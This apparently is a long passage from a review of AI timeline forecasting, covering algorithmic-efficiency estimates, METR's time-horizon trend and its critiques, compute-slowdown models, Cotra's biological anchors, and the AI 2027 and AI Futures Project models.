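Ho's guess is higher partly because it includes post-training, in which developers apply methods such as reinforcement learning to a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Most of the other estimates capture little of this. Ho describes the evidence as shoddy but still believes that efficiency improves several-fold a year, because different approaches support that conclusion. A more direct comparison implies a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on a broad exam. If larger models helped to train gpt-oss-20b, however, this comparison again leaves out some of the compute.

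Agreement between approaches supports the estimates less than it seems to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, argues that three well-known estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, have little to do with one another. Two concern the cost of training, while the third concerns the falling cost of running a finished model, which the post attributes mostly to distillation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists the 2.7-fold yearly gain from published models beside the part of Gundlach and colleagues' total that doesn't depend on scale, only about 9 percent a year.

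Ho's stronger argument against the idea that scale explains nearly everything is that capabilities kept improving over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Better data would explain this more easily than methods that need scale to work. Forethought adds that the low past rate of progress at fixed compute may not predict future progress well. Larger training runs could reveal the value of methods that looked useless at smaller scales, just as a badly built Transformer would still beat an LSTM today. If compute growth stopped, progress could therefore be faster or slower than the 13-month doubling time suggests.

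The tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues use may still be roughly right as long as compute, data and research keep growing as they have. It becomes unreliable when a forecaster holds compute fixed but still assumes the threefold gain from algorithms.

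## METR's time-horizon trend and the effect of slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues avoid that mistake. In their forecast, slower compute growth also slows the discovery of better algorithms. They forecast the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's ability by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the model can complete.

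### Tasks, human times and a fitted curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, which takes a person about three seconds, the AI agent must pick out the shell script from four file names. In an eight-hour task, it must make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Software scores every attempt automatically.

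Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, made more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks the researchers had no such times and used their own estimates. AI agents, which are language models with software that lets them use tools, then tried each task about eight times. For each agent the researchers fitted the curve

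probability of success = σ(s · (log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The number s measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the agent has a 50 percent chance. Suppose an agent has a horizon of one hour and s is 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. It then has a 77 percent chance at a 15-minute task and a 23 percent chance at a four-hour task. Its 80 percent horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times in five, is 12 minutes.

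The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the horizon against release date gave a doubling time of about seven months (207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240). The 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's horizon together. Extending the line gave a central estimate of mid-2029 for reaching a horizon of 167 hours, a month of full-time work. Forecasters have since used this line to estimate when much more general AI will arrive.

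### How the trend changed with the tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) released revised estimates based on 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

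| Estimate | Models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Kinniment and colleagues | November 2026 update | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

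Part of the faster growth comes from the change of tasks. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which steepens the trend between them. But growth was also faster for recent models on the old tasks, with a doubling time of 109 days since 2024. The November rate is close to that, so the figures don't show growth speeding up again during 2026.

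METR's method doesn't use release dates to estimate time horizons, so the exponential growth is "entirely empirical" rather than built in (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). The trend also doesn't show what causes the growth. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four different curves to the revised data about equally well, but the curves give very different forecasts. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with its latest estimates, METR says that an exponential fits the longer record from 2019 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and that it sees no sign of the slowdown needed to fit an S-shaped curve reliably.

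METR claims less for its time-horizon measure than many readers do. In METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Thomas Kwa explains that a five-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI agent can work alone for five hours, since agents usually finish much faster than people. It also doesn't mean a manager can hand over every task shorter than five hours, because some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work that AI can take over. Kwa still stands by the slope of the long-run trend and its extrapolation to one-month tasks around 2030.

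### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill and colleagues tried to work out what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. Write Y for the time horizon, C for training compute, A for the algorithmic multiplier and E for experimental compute, which developers use to test research ideas. The argument starts from two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

The first makes the horizon depend only on effective compute, through an unspecified function F. The second is a standard equation from the economics of ideas, in which better algorithms come from experiments. The parameter λ measures how much extra experimental compute helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

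Suppose that a 1 percent rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ percent. Then

growth of Y = γ · (growth of C + growth of A)

where growth rates are logarithmic.

The next step is to find the growth of A. Dividing the second equation by A shows that A's growth rate is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If the top of this fraction rises faster than the bottom, algorithms improve faster and the bottom catches up. The growth rate settles when both rise equally fast, which gives

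growth of A = (λ/β) · growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that with compute growing as quickly as it has, most of this adjustment takes only months. They then assume that developers keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. Both kinds then grow at the same rate as the total, g, so

growth of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute each grew at a roughly constant rate. If λ and β are fixed, γ must have been constant too, which makes F a power law. If γ stays the same in the future, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon.

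The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections because OpenAI had the most data on both compute and time horizons. These projections imply that its compute will grow at about the past rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI that completes one-month tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as the past trend suggests. AI that completes them 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests.

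The delay is longer at 80 percent reliability because more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown begins. Suppose the horizon doubles every 7 months until 2028 and every 14 months after that. A milestone two doublings beyond the 2028 level arrives 14 months late, and one five doublings beyond it arrives 35 months late. An 80 percent horizon that is five times shorter than the 50 percent horizon needs another 2.3 doublings to reach the same milestone.

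### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first equation with two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. As in Ho and colleagues' estimate from Llama models, compute varies within each family while A stays nearly fixed. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families.

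They inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained about 91 percent of the variation that remained after accounting for those starting levels (a shared-slope R² of 0.906).

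The points levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less training text relative to their size. Adjusting the compute figures for this raised the R² to 0.949. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

This is evidence about a cause, but it comes from only two families, and the levelling off did not quite disappear. A curve with diminishing returns fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. Under that curve, slower compute growth delays one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability by seven years instead of two.

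The slope also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress, since any growth in the horizon that compute does not explain must come from A. The estimate is 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. This is close to the 2.7-fold a year that Ho and colleagues found in published language models.

### The assumption about research

The Llama and Qwen comparison provides no evidence about the second equation, which links experiments to better algorithms. The two straight lines can't support it either, because researchers, spending and training data grew along with experimental compute, so their effects can't be separated. Whitfill and colleagues chose compute as the only research input because they found this plausible and it keeps the result simple. This choice affects the estimated size of a slowdown's effect.

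| What drives better algorithms | Fall in horizon growth if compute growth halves |
|---|---|
| Experimental compute alone | 50% |
| Experimental compute and researchers | About 45% |
| Something that does not slow with compute | About 30% |

The middle row comes from their own check, which replaces E with E^(1−α) · L^α, where L is the number of researchers. They set α to about 0.67, which gives researchers twice the weight of compute. The result barely changes because OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year, so compute still contributed more of the growth in research input despite its smaller weight.

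The last row assumes that training compute grew fivefold a year. At a slope of 0.45, that accounts for roughly 60 percent of the horizon's growth under the seven-month trend. If algorithms would have kept improving anyway, halving the growth of compute slows the horizon's growth by only half of that, or about 30 percent. The test on Llama and Qwen supports a slowdown of that size, and any further slowdown depends on the assumption about research.

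Counting researchers by headcount also leaves out AI agents that do research. Their contribution depends on how capable they are and can grow much faster than 1.6-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues exclude the extreme case, in which AI systems keep improving themselves without more chips. Whitfill has since worked on that feedback loop with Tom Cunningham, according to METR's *Notes*.

Developers might also respond to scarce compute by moving some of it from experiments to training, which is the kind of change in behaviour that the Lucas critique is about. Under these equations, the shift would lengthen the time horizon only a little. If training's share of research compute rose from a tenth to a fifth, training compute would double and experimental compute would fall by a ninth. Once the loss of experiments had its full effect, the horizon would be about 30 percent longer than without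 the shift, which is less than three months of growth at the seven-month doubling time.

### What the faster trend counts against

At the November 2026 rate the horizon grows tenfold a year, nearly twice as fast on a logarithmic scale as in the original trend. For the equations to hold, compute must also have grown nearly twice as fast. At OpenAI, compute and the horizon had risen at almost the same rate, so its research compute would now have to grow about tenfold a year. The company's plan to triple spending on compute in 2026, together with chips that do 1.49 times as much per dollar each year, gives about 4.5-fold growth. Some of that spending also pays for serving customers. METR's investigators were confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration either, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

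The error therefore came from assuming a fixed ratio between compute growth and horizon growth, not from the compute forecast. The forecast had compute growing at about the old rate until 2028, and it can't explain why the horizon grew faster in the meantime. The derivation requires both trends to be straight lines, but the horizon trend had begun to bend upwards by 2024.

Whitfill and colleagues' equations can still be defended in two ways. They were meant to apply only until AI itself speeds up research enough to matter, and that point may have come. A burst of new methods could also have raised A faster than its settled rate for a few years, after which the old ratio would return. Neither defence establishes which ratio a forecaster should use for 2028.

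The 2033 date looks doubtful in any case. Going from a time horizon of 27 hours to one of 167 hours, or one month of work, takes 2.6 doublings. The horizon would reach one month around September 2027 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or in mid-2028 if each takes seven. If compute growth slows on the schedule OpenAI projected, the slowdown will come too late to delay that milestone by much, but it could still delay longer tasks or more reliable performance.

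### Why longer tasks are harder

F contains no account of why an AI agent fails at long tasks. A simple one treats a task as a chain of n steps, with a chance e of a fatal error at each:

probability of success = (1 − e)^n

An agent with an error rate e of 2 percent per step has an even chance of finishing 34 steps, and lowering e to 1 percent raises that to 69. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so if the horizon grows tenfold in a year, the error rate must fall to a tenth of what it was. The philosopher Toby Ord developed this idea in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) and found that it fits METR's data reasonably well.

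Under the formula, every agent's 80 percent horizon is about a third of its 50 percent horizon, so both must double at the same rate. METR found the same doubling rate for both, but its 80 percent horizons were a quarter to a sixth of the 50 percent horizons. Many failures also probably come from a particular step that the agent can't do, rather than from independent slips. According to METR, on tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Random slips would have produced mixed results on nearly all of them.

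In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec (2025) of the UK's AI Security Institute allows the chance of success to differ from step to step. The chance of completing a task is the product of the chances of doing each step well enough, given success on the earlier steps. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which Ududec lets grow as a power of the number of steps, with separate terms for the AI model and the task.

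Certain groups of AI models did better or worse on the same tasks than METR's curve predicted. Ududec's version removed this pattern in the errors, but a similar pattern among groups of tasks remained, and Ududec could not yet explain it. Ududec also set out to explain why the doubling times at 50 and 80 percent match. The match may be partly a product of METR's method. Kwa notes that METR reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve, so they aren't fully independent estimates.

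These models describe how errors add up, but they include neither compute nor data, so they can't forecast a slowdown on their own. A forecast also requires an explanation of why the error rate, e, falls. One possibility is that e is the share of steps that an AI model has not learned to do, which should fall as developers add relevant training examples. Training data grew exponentially while e fell exponentially, which makes the horizon a power law in data. This improves on a trend against time, as Wright's law improves on Moore's, because it gives some idea of when growth in the horizon should slow.

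Data and compute have also grown together, which makes their effects hard to separate, but they have different implications for other kinds of work. If progress depends mainly on practice with similar tasks, gains in programming should carry over poorly to work with few training examples. Kwa reports that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, which fits this prediction. But METR found similar exponential growth across several domains, which suggests a shared driver such as compute, unless developers were collecting data for all of them at once.

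Reinforcement learning connects the two explanations, because it lets developers use compute to give models practice on tasks whose answers a computer can check. It could also explain why the time horizon began growing faster when total compute did not. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of training, so developers could increase its compute faster than the total. If it starts at 5 percent of training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fivefold, its share doubles every year and reaches 40 percent after three years. Soon after that, it can grow no faster than the total.

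If this account is right, growth in the time horizon should eventually slow back down even if compute keeps growing fivefold a year. By November 2026, the doubling time had not returned to seven months. The account also implies that AI models will do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, and METR found some such results in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which AI models designed new evaluations for METR, whose staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

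### Objections to the measure

Critics have questioned nearly every step of METR's method. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to unrealistic tasks and to a small, biased sample of human testers. Kwa replies that errors in the human times hardly affect the long-run slope, because the tasks cover a 10,000-fold range of lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) largely confirms this. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less robust, rising by 28 to 47 percent when people's failed attempts were counted.

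The reply is weaker for recent years. In its January revision, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. A 10,000-fold range is about 13 doublings, so a twofold error at the top of that range changes the long-run slope by roughly a thirteenth. From GPT-4o in 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the horizon doubled about six times, so the same error would change the slope for that period by about a sixth.

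Errors in estimated task times can distort the trend more if they vary with task difficulty. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on a programming benchmark where engineers had estimated how long the tasks would take instead of being timed on them. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. They suspect that the engineers underestimated the times for the easiest tasks most, which would make early models look weaker and progress look faster.

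Equal steps on the graph may also not represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When they plotted ability directly, without converting it to minutes, the trend was almost identical to METR's. The growth is therefore not an artefact of the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, though the labels in minutes may be wrong. Extrapolating to one-month tasks also requires difficulty to keep rising steadily with length beyond the tasks tested so far, and they see no reason why it must.

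Developers' training may also favour the kinds of task METR tests. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Most of these tasks were cybersecurity and machine-learning problems like those developers train their models to solve. METR has since added tasks, but Kwa concedes that developers can train on anything a computer can grade.

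By early 2026 the best models could do nearly all of METR's tasks, so few were hard enough to measure them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. METR's *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent time-horizon estimates by up to 20 percent. METR eventually called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks, and its November update added longer tasks.

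The most important objection for forecasts of AI's effects is that real work is messier than METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as a changing environment. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar pace. However, none of the tasks was as messy as a typical research project. In a separate test, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's software as the people who maintained it. METR bases its horizons on people who lack the maintainers' familiarity with the work, so an agent's horizon is several times shorter when measured against experienced staff.

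Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the trend with company data and calculates that agents reach 80 percent success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. Familiarity with the work could explain much of this gap, but even an 18-fold effect would leave a factor of about two.

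OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to these figures gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October, which is a doubling every five months. The 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Each curve rests on just two success rates, though the 16-minute figure matches Naam's. If the pattern is real, reliable performance on actual research is improving far more slowly than METR's 80 percent trend, and the seven-year delay that Whitfill and colleagues forecast starts from a trend that was already too steep.

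## Timeline models that combine trends with causal assumptions

Whitfill and colleagues left out the case in which AI systems keep speeding up their own development, but other forecasters have built their models around it. Even before modern AI existed, people disagreed about whether past trends are any guide to such a feedback loop.

### Researchers who run on their own chips

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. Hanson, the economist who had modelled history as a series of exponentials, treated advanced AI as the next jump in that series. He counted about four earlier jumps: animal brains 600 million years ago, humans 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. From their timing and size, he estimated that another was perhaps already due, and that the economy would then double every one to four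 weeks or so. Hanson called this an outside view, which means judging a case by the record of similar cases and ignoring its details. Psychologists have found that people more accurately predict when they will finish their own projects this way.

Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, objected that AI would change what had produced the old curves. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, makes the argument with Moore's law. Suppose computing speed doubles every 18 months while human researchers, whose brains stay the same, do the work. Now let the researchers be programs that run on the newest chips. The first doubling still takes 18 months. After it they think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and the whole endless series adds up to 36 months. If x is the logarithm of computing speed, in suitable units, the two cases are

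human researchers: dx/dt = 1

researchers running on the chips: dx/dt = e^x

and the second goes to infinity in finite time.

Yudkowsky wanted to show that the new trend should run well above the old one; he didn't believe it would reach infinity. He cited the Lucas critique because an 18-month doubling time depends on how fast engineers think and how hard their problems are. The doubling time would stay the same as engineers sped up only if chips became harder to design at the same rate.

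Rising difficulty of the kind seen so far would not prevent the explosion. If research effort per doubling rose 18-fold over 25 doublings, as in the earlier example based on Bloom and colleagues, each doubling took about 12 percent more research than the last. The series then adds up to 41 months instead of 36. Delays that thinking can't shorten matter much more. If 9 of the 18 months are spent building factories and running physical tests, the doubling time falls towards 9 months but no further, so progress becomes at most twice as fast and there is no explosion. The record of Moore's law can't show how the 18 months divide, because thinking and waiting have always occurred together.

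Hanson replied that new mechanisms are far too easy to invent. He thought a concept should first prove useful on familiar cases, and nobody had measured the "difficulty" or "knowledge" in Yudkowsky's account. Yudkowsky also complained that Hanson's model allowed for more workers but not for faster or better-designed ones. After reading a draft of the 2013 paper, Hanson answered that leaving a factor out of a formal model doesn't mean the modeler considers it negligible, since every model leaves out something important. Yudkowsky agreed in general but thought the omissions in Hanson's model all lowered its estimate.

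Yudkowsky's better point is about which comparison to use. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compared advanced AI with Moore's law, Hanson compared it with farming and industry, and an online commenter compared it with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. The growth data can't show which comparison is right, so Hanson's forecast also depends on a causal assumption, that whatever set the size of the earlier jumps will set the size of this one. Yudkowsky conceded that his own model gave only vague qualitative predictions, so events could hardly prove it wrong.

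### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy put numbers on the causes. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when a developer could afford the compute to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. The main estimate of the compute needed, using the methods of 2020, was

training compute = F · H · K · P^α

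F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", a second of work at human pace. P is its number of parameters, and K · P^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs. H is the horizon length, roughly how many subjective seconds the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well.

For F, Cotra multiplied an estimate of the human brain's computation by ten, which gives about 10¹⁶ operations. The ratio of parameters to computation came from existing neural networks. H was the biggest uncertainty, with plausible values from one second to several years. Compute rises in proportion to H, and a year has about 30 million seconds, so the median requirement ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations.

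Cotra assigned probabilities to short, medium and long horizons and to three other anchors, based on the human genome, the learning a person does in a lifetime, and all of animal evolution. According to Epoch AI, these six together received 90 percent of the probability, and the remaining 10 percent covered the possibility that all of them were far too low. The other half of the model projected how much effective compute developers would be able to buy.

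| Input | Where it came from | Trend fit or causal guess |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computation | Past hardware prices | Trend fit |
| Spending on training | Recent growth and likely budgets | Trend fit plus a guess about decisions |
| Algorithmic progress | Image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 | Trend fit, then slowed by judgement |
| Training examples needed | Experiments on much smaller models | Measured relation, extended far beyond the data |
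| Operations per second | The human brain | Causal guess |
| Horizon length | Arguments about which skills matter | Causal guess |
| Weight on each anchor | Judgement | Causal guess |

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that combining the model's two halves gave a probability of about 46 percent that the required compute would be attainable by 2050, and Cotra's overall median was 2050. The model also assumes that a lack of effective compute is what keeps developers from building transformative AI, a causal claim not listed in the table.

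### Yudkowsky's criticism and the replies

Yudkowsky attacked that claim in a 2021 essay. He argued that the amount of computation a brain uses is little guide to what a machine of a different design would need, and that averaging several such figures doesn't help if none of them is causally connected to the answer. He also expected someone to find a new approach before 2050 that the report's assumption of steady algorithmic progress couldn't represent, much as people in 1920 could build airplanes that nobody could have built in 1900 at any price. Brain comparisons had been unreliable before. The roboticist Hans Moravec used one in 1988 to predict human-level AI in 2010, and by 1999 he had moved the date to 2040.

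Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, defended the framework as a way to set rough bounds on the date. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, he called it the most informative forecast he knew of, with caveats. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that the report, despite its detail, mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue, as Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Nostalgebraist added that the algorithmic forecast rested on a single paper about image classifiers. Cotra had acknowledged this in the report, admitting to "very little research" on that input. In 2022 Cotra moved the median to 2040.

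### How Cotra's inputs turned out

Nobody can score a median forecast of 2050 yet, so retrospectives check the inputs. Astral Codex Ten uses a comparison by John Crox that covers Cotra's report and Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which built on the report by adding AI's own contribution to research. Both forecasters came close on spending and hardware prices, and both ignored the lengthening of training runs. Their large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to improve by about 30 percent a year, whereas Epoch AI puts the improvement at threefold. They expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale.

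Cotra's source found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, halved every 16 months, a gain of 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress, reasoning that researchers improve faster on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks than they would on the way to transformative AI. That adjustment accounts for about a third of the shortfall from a threefold yearly gain, and the rest comes from the source's own estimate. The threefold figure is itself uncertain, because estimates for language models run from 1.6-fold to tenfold a year and part of the gain may depend on compute.

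Alexander argues that the biological guesses hardly mattered, because the high and low anchors cancelled out and a few orders of magnitude make little difference when the gap is twelve. A rough calculation suggests that the guesses mattered more than that. It starts from 10²³ operations in 2020, about what it took to train GPT-3, and assumes constant growth, which Cotra did not assume.

| Compute required | Reached if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year | Reached at 10.7-fold a year |
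|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ operations | 2034 | 2028 |
| 10³⁸ operations | 2047 | 2035 |

At the growth rate Cotra expected, moving from one end of the horizon range to the other shifts the forecast date by 13 years. Correcting the growth rate shifts it by 6 to 12 years. The requirement, which could not be estimated from any trend, therefore affected the date at least as much as the error in the growth rate.

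*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a forum reply, mainly argues that Cotra got the compute requirement wrong, and that estimating it was the hard part. Rough estimates work when every factor is about right. If five factors are each off by a factor of two in a random direction, their product is typically off by a factor of about five. But averaging can't correct for a factor that is unrelated to the answer. The evolution anchor adds up the computation of all animals' nervous systems, and over 90 percent of that computation belongs to nematode worms. The reply also counts models that reason at length before answering as the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind, while Alexander thinks that shift is too small to qualify. Both agree that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than 2050, though Alexander thinks the existing approach succeeded early and no new one was needed.

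Crox's corrected inputs move the date in Davidson's model to 2030, which Alexander takes as a sign that the method was sound. However, the date matches current opinion, which is itself a forecast. *Takeoff speeds update*, a similar exercise, shows how much a guess can contribute to such a shift. Newer figures for compute and algorithms moved Davidson's date from 2040 to late 2034. Leaving the trends unchanged but assuming that AI systems of 2024 could already automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks moved it to 2032. Together, the two changes gave late 2028, and the average across a central, an aggressive and a conservative scenario was 2030. The post acknowledges that the 2.5 percent figure is hard to ground in data.

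### The curve in AI 2027

By 2025 forecasters could extrapolate the time horizon instead of relying on comparisons with the brain. That April the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027*, with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that can do the work of a programming staff 30 times the size of its developer's, in which everyone is as good as the developer's best programmer and works 30 times as fast. One version of the model extended METR's time-horizon trend, added a speed-up from AI's help with research, and allowed the horizon to grow faster than exponentially.

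The reason for the steeper curve was theoretical. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, so if such an AI ever arrives, the curve must reach infinity by then. This argument may well be right, but it doesn't show when the curve starts to bend upward or how sharply.

Suppose the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time before it. Then n doublings take

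D · (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

months. If D is 5 and r is 0.9, this can never exceed 50 months, however many doublings remain. The table gives the time needed to reach a horizon of one working month.

| Horizon today | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling 10 percent shorter than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 47 months | 31 months |
| 15 seconds | 76 months | 40 months |
| 15 milliseconds | 126 months | 47 months |

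Lowering the starting value by a factor of 60,000 delays the milestone by more than six years on the exponential curve but by only 15 months on the steeper one. Choosing the steeper curve therefore largely determines the date, regardless of the data on AI systems. This was the central objection of titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. *The practical value of flawed models* also reports distrusting the curve and setting its probability to about zero when trying out the code.

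The curve in the table also fits the past badly. If the horizon was 110 minutes in 2025 and the next doubling would take five months, the earlier doublings must have taken longer, and the curve needs about ten years to rise from GPT-2's 2 seconds to 110 minutes, when the actual rise took six. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal demanded too close a match with past data in several places. A defender can say that doubling times had only just begun to shorten, but then the past data would not be evidence for or against the curve.

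Eli Lifland, who worked on the model, replied that publishing the least bad model lets others see the reasoning and improve on it. In June 2025 he released a revised version, which titotal judged to have addressed some of the objections but not most of them. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) made a fuller correction that December. With its middle settings, the old model had predicted the superhuman coder for January 2027, or September 2028 with a plain exponential. The new model predicted December 2031.

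About two of the five years came from changes to how the model treated AI's help with research. The forecasters found that they had unknowingly assumed that better algorithms never get harder to find, so that doubling the speed of research would permanently double the growth rate of efficiency. The code also overestimated the speed-up from AI systems between the present and the superhuman coder, partly because of a bug. Another year came from adding experimental compute as an input, another from slower growth in computing and staff, and the last from new parameter estimates. The famous curve made a difference of 20 months. Errors in the causal part of the model distorted the forecast at least as much, and they were also present in the plain exponential version.

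### The AI Futures Model

The replacement, the AI Futures Model, has 33 parameters. It first forecasts when an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a developer's entire coding staff, will arrive, then when an AI will match the research judgement of the best human scientist, and then how fast such systems will improve themselves. Lifland and Kokotajlo each entered their own estimates. They say data support only some of the values and the rest are intuitive guesses.

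The most troublesome parameter is the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. METR notes that there is little data on it and that it can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. Kokotajlo's settings gave 2029 with a curve steeper than exponential. A plain exponential gave 2034, or 2030 with the recent doubling time of about four months.

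It's also unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder needs. Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month at 80 percent reliability would be enough, or whether it would have to be a hundred years. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, or almost three and a half years if each doubling takes four months. Measuring present systems can't narrow that range, because the uncertainty is about what a given horizon on METR's scale would mean for real work.

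The final stage again depends on whether each doubling takes less time than the one before, as in Yudkowsky's series, where each took half as long. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. In the new model, the middle estimate of this ratio is 1.2 if only research judgement improves, so progress from that source alone slows down. But the ratio is below one in 38 percent of simulations. Kokotajlo thought that disputes over how to model this stage mattered more than evidence about the parameters.

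In early 2026 both forecasters moved their dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They had cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo had also reduced the required horizon from three years to one because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that judgement alone makes his date about six months earlier.

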